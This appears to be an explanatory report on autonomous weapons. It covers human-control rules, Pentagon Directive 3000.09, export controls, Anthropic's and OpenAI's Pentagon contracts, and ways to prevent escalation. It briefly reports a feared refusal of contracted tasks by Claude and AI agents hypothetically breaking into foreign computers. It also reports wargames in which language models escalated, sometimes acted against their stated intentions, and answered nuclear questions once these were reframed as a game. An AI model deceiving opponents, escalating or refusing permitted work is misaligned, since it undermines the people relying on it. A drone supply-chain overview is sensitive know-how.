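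If a rule requires human supervision until the moment of the strike, a drone that loses contact with its operator has to abort the strike, so the enemy can defeat every drone that obeys the rule by jamming it. Armies under fire are unlikely to accept that for long. A rule could instead let the drone continue to the chosen target, as drones with terminal guidance do in Ukraine. A person would still have decided what to attack, but nobody could call off the strike if a civilian walked up to the target in the last few seconds.

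Jamming therefore gives armies a strong reason to use terminal guidance. It gives them a weaker reason to let drones choose their own targets, since an operator who loses the link early in the flight may not have found a target yet. Some drones in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable, which an enemy cannot jam, but the cable limits their range and can snag. The drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia had no antenna for reaching an operator, so people could control them only by choosing the target profile, the area and the moment of launch. A requirement to control those choices would have applied to these drones, whereas a requirement to supervise them would have ruled them out.

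Speed is a different obstacle, because even a perfect radio link does not help an operator who has no time. If a ship's radar detects a missile 25 kilometres away, approaching at 900 metres per second, the crew has about 28 seconds before it hits. If several missiles arrive together, the crew cannot assess them one by one. At sea, a reasonable form of control is for the crew to decide in advance when to switch the guns to automatic mode, and to watch for airliners while it is on.

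The same argument is less persuasive for weapons that search for targets. An army hunting launchers in farmland largely sets its own pace, although a launcher may drive off while an officer studies the picture. But armed forces also want the advantage of speed. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The new version describes current practice, in which "a human initiates actions", and future systems in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

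The doctrine also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but offers none. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both accounts can be true, since the official was describing the present and the doctrine is about the future. The reference to adversaries is more worrying, because if each side gives up human approval expecting the other to do so, both may end up with less control than either wanted.

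### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and last rewrote in January 2023. It requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. The Pentagon's own reviews have to establish that a design meets this requirement, as Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the Bloomberg report, also notes.

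Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development begins and again before the armed forces field them. They look for evidence that the weapon will work as intended in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon should also complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or prompt the operator for further input. Some weapons are exempt from this senior review, including certain operator-supervised defences that protect bases and vehicles from sudden attacks. The deputy secretary can also waive the review if the military need is urgent.

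This procedure has advantages over a general promise of human control. Named officials have to approve a particular weapon, early enough to demand changes. But the directive does not prohibit any category of autonomous weapon or require a person to approve each strike. Outsiders seldom learn what the reviewers decided. And because the directive is an internal policy, the government can change it without asking Congress or any other country.

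The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the secretary of war, as the administration calls the defense secretary, 90 days to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon must then review the directive every year to keep up with AI's capabilities. The memorandum also requires the military's AI systems to respect the chain of command and holds commanders accountable for how their forces use them. These requirements concern who gives the orders and don't specify how much a commander must know about a target before a weapon attacks it.

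The deadline passed on 3 September 2026, apparently without a published replacement, so the 2023 version presumably still applies. In a letter to the Pentagon in June, Senator Gallego (2026) asked what safeguards protect civilians in countries that host American forces. He also asked how the department balances rapid adoption against the danger that adversaries will manipulate autonomous weapons into causing friendly fire or civilian deaths. The usual idea of control does not fully account for this danger, because an operator may supervise a weapon attentively and still approve the wrong strike if an enemy has fed its sensors false data.

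An annual review makes sense for a technology that changes this quickly, but it also makes the American standard less useful to other governments, because they cannot count on it lasting. Even if the Pentagon keeps the directive's central phrase, people could end up doing considerably less if officials come to regard monitoring as an "appropriate" level of judgment.

### Which risks human control reduces

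Human control is most useful for preventing mistaken attacks. Even if its software is poor, a munition that searches for 20 minutes over empty fields has fewer chances to hit the wrong thing than one that roams for three hours. Supervision is less reliable. Trained people were in charge of the batteries in both fatal Patriot accidents of 2003, but in the second, an officer did not realise that his order would make a launcher fire.

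The requirement can also make it clearer who has to answer for a wrongful strike, because a particular person must set the limits or approve the target. But the wrong person could take the blame. A junior operator could be held responsible for approving a strike when his generals had decided to give him only ten seconds to do so.

A requirement of human control does less to answer the moral objection to machines that decide whom to kill. Limits on time and area still leave the choice of victim to a sensor, and hurried human approval is little better. People who hold this objection need a ban on weapons that target people, or a rule under which someone really considers each strike. Such a rule would also make it harder for an army to carry out a massacre with a swarm, since the army would need many willing operators. But terrorists would ignore the rule, and so would most rulers willing to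 fire on their own citizens. It also would not stop the weapons from spreading or make leaders more reluctant to go to war.

Escalation between states is even harder to prevent, because it can happen while everybody obeys the rule. Suppose two rival navies patrol a strait with armed, uncrewed boats. Each boat stays inside a defined area, may attack only warships, and has an officer who watches its video and can stop it. The areas overlap. One boat turns sharply to avoid a fishing vessel, and the other side's software reports an attack run. That side's officer has 20 seconds to decide. He cannot see the fishing vessel, fears losing his boat, and approves warning shots. The first boat's officer sees only that someone has opened fire, and approves a response. Both officers exercised judgment, and both may have acted lawfully given what they knew, but their countries are now shooting at each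 other.

More careful officers might have avoided this, and human control at least gives someone a chance to hesitate. On some readings, however, the experts' text does not require even that. Türkiye said in September 2026 that the text does not rule out autonomous functions within parameters that a person has authorised beforehand, "including for self-protection". On that reading, both navies could program their boats to return fire automatically and still meet the requirement. Each navy would control its own boats in the sense of the text without knowing how the other's would react.

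## What can export rules and suppliers' own restrictions do?

Export controls require sellers to get permission before sending weapons, parts, software or know-how abroad. They apply earlier than a requirement of human control, which covers armed forces that already have autonomous weapons. Some software companies also restrict how customers may use their products, even when the customer is their own government.

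### How far the weapons have spread

Many states and armed groups now have drones that a person steers, but there is much less evidence of autonomous drones outside a few armies. Most transfers of large armed drones are between governments. In spring 2025, for example, Saudi Arabia asked to buy more than 100 MQ-9 Reapers from the United States, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint, *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports*.

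Weapons sold to a government can also end up with an armed group. In May 2025 Amnesty International identified Chinese guided bombs that drones can drop in areas of Sudan where a paramilitary force was fighting the army. It concluded that the United Arab Emirates had almost certainly passed them on, which the Emirates denied. People steer the drones that carry such bombs, so the case is evidence about supply routes rather than autonomy.

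Small drones are cheap enough that price is hardly an obstacle. DroneXL's *US Commerce Department drone export controls* (2026) says that a $500 commercial drone and $300 goggles for its operator can together destroy a $5 million tank. One of the guidance modules sold in Ukraine would add $50 to $100.

Wreckage gives some idea of which parts autonomous drones need. The V2U is a Russian drone that reportedly selects its own targets. Ukraine's military intelligence service said in June 2025 that the drone's computer contained a Jetson Orin module, which the American chip company Nvidia sells for robots. Ukraine is a party to the war, but a part number is easier to check than a claim about how a drone behaves. There is not yet a well-documented public case of an armed group using a drone that chose its own target.

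### The main export regimes

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an informal agreement from 1987 in which 35 governments coordinate their exports of missiles and drones. It divides these systems into two categories (Kimball, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*). Category I includes any missile or drone that can carry 500 kg for at least 300 km, roughly what a simple nuclear warhead would require, and members are supposed to refuse nearly all such exports. Category II includes drones that can fly 300 km with a smaller load, and members decide on these case by case.

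Autonomy appears in the MTCR's control list mainly in an entry for smaller drones that can also spray more than 20 litres of liquid or powder. The entry exists because such drones could be used in chemical and biological attacks, and in it "autonomous" means that the drone can fly and navigate by itself. A quadcopter that searches for people within five kilometres is below all of these thresholds.

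The United States has loosened its reading of the rules twice. In July 2020 it stopped presuming that it would refuse exports of large drones that fly slower than 800 km/h, the trade site Airforce Technology reported. On 15 September 2025 the State Department said it would review drone exports much as it reviews fighter aircraft exports, which opened the way for the Saudi sale. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) reports that Washington had been asking the other members to relax the guidelines for certain drones since 2017. In January 2026 the Commerce Department also eased licensing for some civilian drones going to close partners, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *BIS revises licensing requirements for commercial UAVs*. These changes concern speed, flight time and destination, so a drone that picks its own targets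 benefits from them as much as one with a pilot.

In the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 states keep common lists of military goods and of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Each state makes its own licensing decisions. The military list covers any drone specially designed for military use, along with software specially designed for it, so a factory-built loitering munition needs an export licence whether or not it is autonomous. The dual-use list covers drones that can fly out of their operator's sight for at least an hour, or for half an hour if they can also cope with strong gusts. A hobby drone with a 20-minute battery is on neither list unless someone converts it into a weapon. Members can change the lists only by consensus, so Russia, which is a member, can block changes. China and Iran are not members.

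The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which has more than 110 parties, is legally binding, unlike both regimes. A government must refuse an export if it knows that the buyer would use the weapons for genocide, crimes against humanity or attacks directed against civilians. In other cases, it must assess the risk of serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law and refuse the export if that risk is "overriding", a word the treaty does not define.

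This test suits autonomous weapons better than a limit on range does. If a police force with a record of shooting protesters wants drones that recognise people, the danger is obvious even if the drones fly only two kilometres. But the exporting government judges its own sale, and the treaty covers only certain classes of conventional arms, their ammunition and their parts. A camera drone with a homemade charge may not fit any of them. The United States, Russia and Iran are not parties to the treaty. China is, but if Amnesty is right about Sudan, the treaty would have blocked the sale only if Chinese officials had foreseen what the first buyer would do with the bombs.

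### One drone's supply chain

If an armed group wants to build a drone that can fly a few kilometres and attack any military truck it recognises, most of what it needs is on sale to the public.

| Item | Usual source | What a licence can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Airframe | Hobby shops, or a 3D printer | Almost nothing |
| Motors and battery | Suppliers of racing and camera drones | Very little, since controls mostly cover larger engines |
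| Daylight camera | Consumer electronics | Almost nothing |
| Thermal camera, for use at night | Specialist makers, though cheap models exist | Many of the faster and sharper models |
| Processor | Makers of small computers for robots | Sales to embargoed countries and buyers; elsewhere anyone can order one |
| Targeting software | Free recognition programs, retrained on pictures of trucks | Software that a company wrote for a weapon, but not the free code |
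| Explosive charge | Military stocks, theft or improvisation | Legal sales of military explosives |

The software that makes the drone autonomous is the hardest item for officials to stop. Researchers publish general programs for recognising objects, and the Wassenaar lists exempt software in the public domain. The group would still have to collect pictures, retrain the program and test it, which takes skill. A group without that skill might try to get a trained program from an arms manufacturer. A government can require a licence for that transfer, but the program fits on a memory card, so customs officers are unlikely to find it. The requirement works mainly because manufacturers fear fines and prosecution.

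A finished guidance module, with camera, processor and software on one board, is a more promising subject for an export rule. It is a physical product that fits almost any small drone, so one licensing decision could affect thousands of weapons. The rule would need careful wording, because some civilian drones use similar tracking to film cyclists and skiers. It would not stop a group that can assemble its own module, but it would hinder groups that can fly a drone but not program one, which are probably more numerous.

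China's export rules matter more for ordinary parts than any Western government's, because Chinese factories dominate the market for small drones. Since 2023 China has required licences to export some drone engines, thermal cameras and other equipment, and it forbids exports of civilian drones for military use. But Russia and Ukraine have both kept building drones with Chinese parts.

### Controls on parts for Russia and Iran

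Iran had been under American trade restrictions for decades when it began supplying Shahed-136 attack drones to Russia. CNN reported in January 2023 that Ukrainian intelligence had examined 52 components from one of the drones and traced 40 to 13 American companies. The rest came from companies in Canada, Switzerland, Japan, Taiwan and China. Many of the components were common electronic parts with civilian uses.

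Russia has faced much broader controls since its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The United States, the European Union, Japan and others now require licences for nearly all electronics that its arms industry might use. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated in January 2024 that Russia still imported about $8.8 billion of the goods most useful on the battlefield in the first ten months of 2023, only 10 percent less than before the controls.

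This figure probably makes the controls look weaker than they were, because it measures spending rather than quantity. Researchers at the Bank of Finland estimated in 2025 that Chinese sellers had raised prices for controlled goods by 87 percent for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 percent for other buyers. If Russia was paying 50 percent more by 2023, a 10 percent fall in spending would mean about 40 percent fewer goods. Even so, Russia has evidently obtained enough parts to greatly increase its drone production.

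Buyers mostly evade the controls through middlemen. A trading company in a country that does not apply the controls orders the parts, names a civilian customer as the final user and ships them to the real buyer. If a government blacklists the company, its owners can register another. Manufacturers sell common chips by the million through distributors and often don't know where the chips end up.

Chip controls are better at slowing the mass production of drones than at preventing a single attack on a marketplace. Higher prices hurt an army that uses huge numbers of drones much more than they hurt an armed group. If each drone's processor costs $200 more, a group that wants 50 drones pays another $10,000, while an army that wants a million pays another $200 million. Officials can also notice large orders more easily, which would help against anyone assembling the very large swarms that some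 researchers regard as weapons of mass killing.

### Who benefits from export rules?

Countries without a large arms industry can object that export rules protect the arsenals of the states that write them. These rules limit what other countries can buy, but not what the seller's own forces can keep. A transfer ban that is part of a wider treaty is fairer in this respect, because the treaty's members also give up the weapon themselves.

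The American record gives this objection some support. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* reports that an unnamed official said the 2025 change would put the United States ahead of Türkiye and China as a seller of drones. Kimball writes that the 2020 change followed years of lobbying by arms manufacturers. Ford (2020), the assistant secretary of state in charge, defended his own policy in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* as a responsible way to apply the regime. A country that Washington turned down in 2015 could reasonably wonder whether the refusal had much to do with restraint. Still, even a refusal made for selfish reasons can protect the people in the market by keeping drones from the armed group.

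Another complaint is that strict exporters lose customers to less strict ones. According to the Reuters report, the Emirates and some Eastern European countries had struggled to buy the best American drones. Türkiye sold its Bayraktar TB2 to more than 30 countries. The TB2 carries about 150 kg, far below the Category I threshold, so Türkiye could sell it widely while remaining a member of the MTCR. A strict exporter that loses a sale also loses influence over how the buyer uses its drones, because it doesn't supply the training, spare parts and software updates.

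Some analysts want much looser rules. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* argues that spreading American missiles and drones to selected partners is part of the solution. However, the claim that another supplier will sell the weapon anyway could justify almost any export, and it is true only if another supplier makes an equivalent. Many countries now make medium-sized armed drones, but far fewer companies make reliable targeting software and keep it up to date, so withholding the software would probably have more effect than withholding the drones. The Washington Institute's *How Washington’s Drone Policy Is Catching Up to Reality* welcomes the 2025 change but asks for updated non-proliferation standards and strong safeguards. A condition on autonomous targeting would fit well among them.

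### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Companies can also restrict the use of their products by contract. The best-known attempt is by Anthropic, the American developer of the AI model Claude, which American defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. The terms for military users allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see directly how the Pentagon used the model.

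In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that a mistake could have grave consequences.

The Pentagon held that the government decides how to fight within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call the company in real time if it needed an exception. If so, that would have been a serious practical problem, because a commander in battle can't realistically wait for a company to respond. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

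On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, the Pentagon would either designate it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The court later noted that these threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

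### What the courts decided

The government had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic went to two courts. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in California on 26 March. She decided the main questions on 27 August, holding that the government had violated the constitutional protection of free speech by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had denied the company a fair procedure. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

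The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, because it did not want to manage the military's access to AI during an active conflict. On 25 September it upheld the designation two to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the question depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The Pentagon could therefore treat the company as a risk without showing that the company had bad intent.

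The court's majority thought the Pentagon had reason to fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the contract allowed. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the government had dropped its claim that the company could tamper with a model already in use. The court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

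On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, since it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and can bar contractors from using it in defence work. The September ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using it.

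Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that no company can keep its safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to such a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to a supplier providing essential software while keeping control over lawful military uses of it. An army needs to know that its software will work when needed. Ending the contract would have addressed much of this concern, but not the risk from contractors who build Claude into other products that the Pentagon buys.

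### What other suppliers accepted

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to use eight other companies' technology on its classified networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) lists them as Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. The German broadcaster DW reported that the Pentagon described the purpose as "lawful operational use". Google's agreement reportedly allows "any lawful government purpose", according to Hiru News' *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies*.

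OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" but says it kept limits, including a red line against using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War*. The contract is weaker, since the clause quoted by the blogger drew337494 in *Perfectly Transparent* rules out independently directing such weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each strike, so the clause may prohibit very little.

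The Pentagon is also due to revise the directive. OpenAI says its contract locks in the rules as they stood when it signed. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) examines the contract's published wording under American contract law and Supreme Court precedent and concludes that OpenAI appears to be wrong.

OpenAI's technical controls may restrict the Pentagon more than the contract does. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* says that the company's models run only in the cloud and not on "edge devices", which would include a computer inside a drone. OpenAI also runs its own software to check whether the Pentagon stays within the limits. A drone could still receive targets from a model in the cloud as long as its radio link worked, so the strength of these controls depends largely on what OpenAI's checks would catch. Outsiders cannot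 judge this because, according to the *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) from Senator Warren's office, the Pentagon has published no meaningful information about the contractual safeguards.

These restrictions apply to large, general-purpose models, which could help plan attacks or coordinate many drones. They would not have affected the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, whose software was far simpler. When one company refused the Pentagon's terms, others accepted them within months. One supplier's refusal can delay a government or draw attention to what it wants to do, but it won't prevent an autonomous weapon if a competitor sells a good enough substitute. A law that set the same limit for every supplier would remove that problem within one country, but it would not remove competition from abroad.

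## How can states reduce the risk of accidents and escalation?

States with autonomous weapons can end up fighting each other even if they all obey the law and none wants a war. *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, distinguishes accidental escalation, which follows from something nobody planned, such as a collision, from inadvertent escalation, in which a government acts on purpose but does not foresee how the other side will respond. Confidence-building measures, such as hotlines and agreed procedures, can make both less likely without limiting anyone's arsenal.

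### How a clash can start without an order

Suppose a blue navy and a red navy patrol the same strait with armed, uncrewed boats. The blue boat switches on its targeting radar when an unknown vessel comes within 1,000 metres at high speed. The red boat fires warning shots if a targeting radar stays on it for five seconds. Each boat shoots back if it detects gunfire aimed at it. Lawyers on both sides have approved these rules as self-defence, and both boats did well in tests.

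| Time | What happens | What people know |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The red boat, 1,200 metres away and moving at 20 metres per second, turns towards the blue boat to avoid a drifting log | Nothing |
| 10 seconds | It comes within 1,000 metres, and the blue boat switches on its targeting radar | Nothing |
| 15 seconds | The red boat fires warning shots | Nothing |
| 17 seconds | The blue boat detects gunfire and shoots at the red boat | Nothing |
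| 19 seconds | The red boat shoots back | Nothing |
| 1 minute | Duty officers on both sides see an alert | The other side is shooting |
| 10 minutes | Fleet commanders put their other vessels on higher alert | The other fleet is preparing for something |
| 30 minutes | Both heads of government receive a first report | The other side started it |

In one scenario, boats from a blue fleet and a red fleet start shooting five seconds after the radar comes on and 45 seconds before anyone sees an alert. Blue officers find in their records that a red boat charged at theirs and fired first, while red officers find that a blue boat targeted theirs as it steered around a log. Both records are accurate, but each fleet's precautions now look to the other like preparations for an attack. CNAS points out that the side that attacks effectively first usually wins in naval missile warfare, so a commander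 who expects an attack has a reason to strike without waiting for his government.

Neither navy could have found this problem in its own tests, because neither has the other's software to test against. Much simpler programs have got into similar loops. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon let software set their prices for a biology book about flies. One program charged 1.27 times the rival's price and the other charged slightly less than its rival's, so each round raised both prices by about 27 percent. The book's price reached more than $23 million before anyone stepped in.

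A longer delay before firing would help. If both boats had to wait two minutes, the duty officers would see the alert before either boat fired. But a boat that waits while the other doesn't may be sunk, and neither navy can see what delay the other has programmed. Drawing on workshops held in 2021 and 2022, *Arms Control Tomorrow* (Bugos, 2023) also warns of an arms race in which rivals keep deploying new systems to preserve an advantage. In the strait, such a race would lead both navies to keep shortening their delays.

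### What accidents and wargames show

There is no well-documented public case of two autonomous weapons starting a fight between states, and CNAS acknowledges that few major wars have begun by accident. Its best example of a misunderstanding that led to war is the second Gulf of Tonkin incident of 1964. In bad weather, American forces mistook false radar returns for an attack by North Vietnamese torpedo boats, and the United States then went to war. But the American defence secretary appears to have lied to Congress to promote deeper involvement, so the radar error may have been as much a pretext as a cause.

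Other incidents ended peacefully. In March 2022 an Indian BrahMos missile landed in a thinly populated part of Pakistan. India described the launch as an accident. *Time to Act* (Wallin and Reddie, 2023) recalls fears that Pakistan would respond in kind, but it did not. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike. In March 2023 a Russian fighter collided with an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, but no battle followed.

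In *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024), Shugart, a retired American submarine officer who also led the CNAS study, argues that uncrewed craft can be stabilising because losing a machine causes less anger than losing a crew, so governments can use them as a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder. That is plausible for drones that are simply shot down, but a drone that automatically shoots back at a crewed aircraft would remove much of the benefit.

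*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong et al., RAND Corporation, 2020) describes a wargame about a future crisis in East Asia. Players put their forces on different autonomy settings to signal their resolve, and the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that nobody had intended. A single game can show that this kind of escalation is possible, but not how often it would occur.

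Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes a later exercise on safety rules, run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution. In the scenario, set six years in the future, the United States sent an aircraft carrier group to support the Philippines against China in the South China Sea, and both powers deployed large fleets of uncrewed submarines, boats and aircraft. The participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules even if China rejected or broke them. But Shugart writes that scenario exercises indicate such measures may be ineffective in a full-blown crisis.

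### Crises played by language models

Researchers have also run simulated crises in which language models replace human leaders. Two well-known studies from 2024 used models that are now long out of date. Rivera and colleagues tested five models, each in simulations where eight copies of the same model ran eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. All five showed some tendency to escalate. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that these models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

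In Payne's own study, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash controlled rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. In each turn, both players moved at the same time. Each announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match it, from options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player learned that this was an accident. The opponent, like the officers in the strait, could see the action but not the reason for it.

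No model gave in or withdrew, although they sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. Strategic nuclear attacks occurred, but rarely. Deadlines made a large difference. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline but won three quarters of those with one, while Claude won every game without a deadline and a third of those with one. Each model played only 12 games against its rivals, so the exact percentages mean little. Still, Payne describes one model that was passive in open-ended games but became willing to use nuclear weapons when a deadline threatened it with defeat. Testing a system only without time pressure could therefore be quite misleading.

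The wording of a question can affect a model's answer as much as the crisis it describes. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gives nine models the same crisis between a nuclear-armed country and one without nuclear weapons, and varies only the language of the prompt. Its subtitle suggests asking in Japanese to avoid a recommendation to strike. Several models refused to answer when the researchers asked directly about a nuclear strike, but took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. Human leaders are also sensitive to framing, though presumably much less to the language of a briefing.

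Simulated players can help planners find sequences of moves they had not considered and replay a crisis many times with one change. They cannot show how likely a real war is, because a model loses nothing if its fictional country is destroyed, and its moves may be aimed only at winning the game. Human players also know that nobody will die, but some have worked in governments and know how slowly information reaches a minister. The software in an uncrewed boat is usually not a language model, so the results apply more to AI systems that advise leaders than to autonomous weapons.

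### An incidents agreement for uncrewed craft

The United States and the Soviet Union signed their Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972, after years of harassment between their ships and aircraft. Captains had to follow the international rules for avoiding collisions, announce manoeuvres with agreed signals and stay out of the other navy's formations. They could not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. Both governments had to give several days' notice of exercises that might endanger shipping, and their naval officers met every year to discuss complaints. Collisions and near-collisions became fewer and less severe, according to CNAS, though two Soviet warships still bumped American ones in the Black Sea in 1988.

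In a report for CNAS (2021), Horowitz and Scharre proposed an agreement on autonomous incidents that would apply this approach to uncrewed craft. Russia Matters' *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* argues that the time is ripe, because military AI is now mature enough to use but its future form is still open to influence. No such agreement exists yet. Combining the 1972 rules with proposals from CNAS and Shugart, an agreement could require the following:

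- Distance: uncrewed craft keep an agreed distance from the other side's vessels and follow the normal rules on who gives way.
- Targeting: neither side points weapons or targeting radars at the other's craft in peacetime.
- Interference: neither side blinds the other's navigation sensors or jams its control links, which could cause a collision.
- Contact: each side provides radio frequencies on which a crewed ship can communicate with a nearby uncrewed craft.
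- Loss of control: a state tells the other when one of its craft has "gone rogue" and no longer responds.

The targeting rule would have stopped the clash in the strait after ten seconds. A loss-of-control notice would not have helped, because both boats were working as their owners intended.

China and the United States already have a 2014 memorandum on encounters at sea and a 2015 supplement on encounters in the air. Both also take part in a multinational code for unplanned encounters at sea. Shugart finds that the memorandum's definitions appear to exclude uncrewed warships. Under the memorandum, commanders should not shine lasers at the other side's personnel, but no provision covers blinding a drone's camera. Other rules of the sea call for a lookout, which an uncrewed boat cannot provide. The two countries have already had a dispute over an uncrewed craft. In December 2016, a Chinese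 navy crew seized an American underwater drone off the Philippines and returned it five days later.

Closing these gaps would not prevent deliberate harassment. Shugart notes that the Russian pilot's behaviour over the Black Sea would have violated the 1972 agreement if the American drone had carried a crew. But the pilot dumped fuel on the drone and flew in front of it, so a better definition probably would not have stopped him.

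### Markings, zones, notices and tests

Special lights, painted symbols or radio broadcasts could show that a boat has no crew, so other captains would know not to expect a human response. They could check fairly easily that the boat was marked, but not whether software or a distant operator was controlling it. Markings also have a disadvantage for the owner. A rival may provoke a marked boat to find out how it has been programmed, which CNAS mentions as a way of gathering intelligence.

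No-go zones would keep armed craft apart. Permanent zones are unlikely in the seas around China, where the two governments disagree about who may sail where. Shugart suggests that when tension rises, either military could instead announce an area where its uncrewed craft will operate unarmed. The other side could check this by sight if the craft normally carry their weapons on the outside, but much less easily if they carry them inside the hull.

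States can agree more easily to give notice of exercises, because these notices reveal little. A navy might announce that 20 uncrewed boats will practise high-speed turns in a given area on Tuesday, so that nobody mistakes the turns for an attack. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want states to also disclose deployments of autonomous weapons and their broad capabilities. Armed forces are likely to resist this, since surprise is part of a weapon's value.

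States could reduce the risk from the software itself by agreeing on shared test standards. Wallin and Reddie argue that existing international standards bodies could help governments agree on how to establish that an AI system behaves appropriately. For example, two navies could agree on 50 test encounters that every armed autonomous boat must pass, including one in which another vessel swerves towards it by mistake. Each navy could run the tests privately, without showing its code. However, its rival would have to trust the reported results, which might no longer apply after a software update.

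### Hotlines and the US-China channel

After shots are fired, leaders need a quick way to ask the other side whether it meant to attack. In the strait, a call within the first ten minutes might have kept both fleets from going on higher alert. The United States and the Soviet Union had such links, but China has often rebuffed American attempts to restore military contacts. According to Shugart, Chinese officials seem to regard these links as a reward for less hostile behaviour, and they deliberately make encounters look dangerous to discourage American operations near China. If he is right, China sees some advantage in the uncertainty that a hotline would reduce. But Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to reopen military talks, Lawfare reported.

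On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) says the two governments also set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November.

The AI incident channel planned by the US and China seems to be mainly for civilian AI. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect it to cover AI agents that break into computers in the other country, or an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Both governments would need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. A clash between uncrewed boats may not qualify, and the officials who understand AI models are unlikely to know where the boats are.

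Progress since September has been slow, at least in public. Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would share testing methods and create a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. By the end of the month, apparently no one had publicly confirmed that the channel was working.

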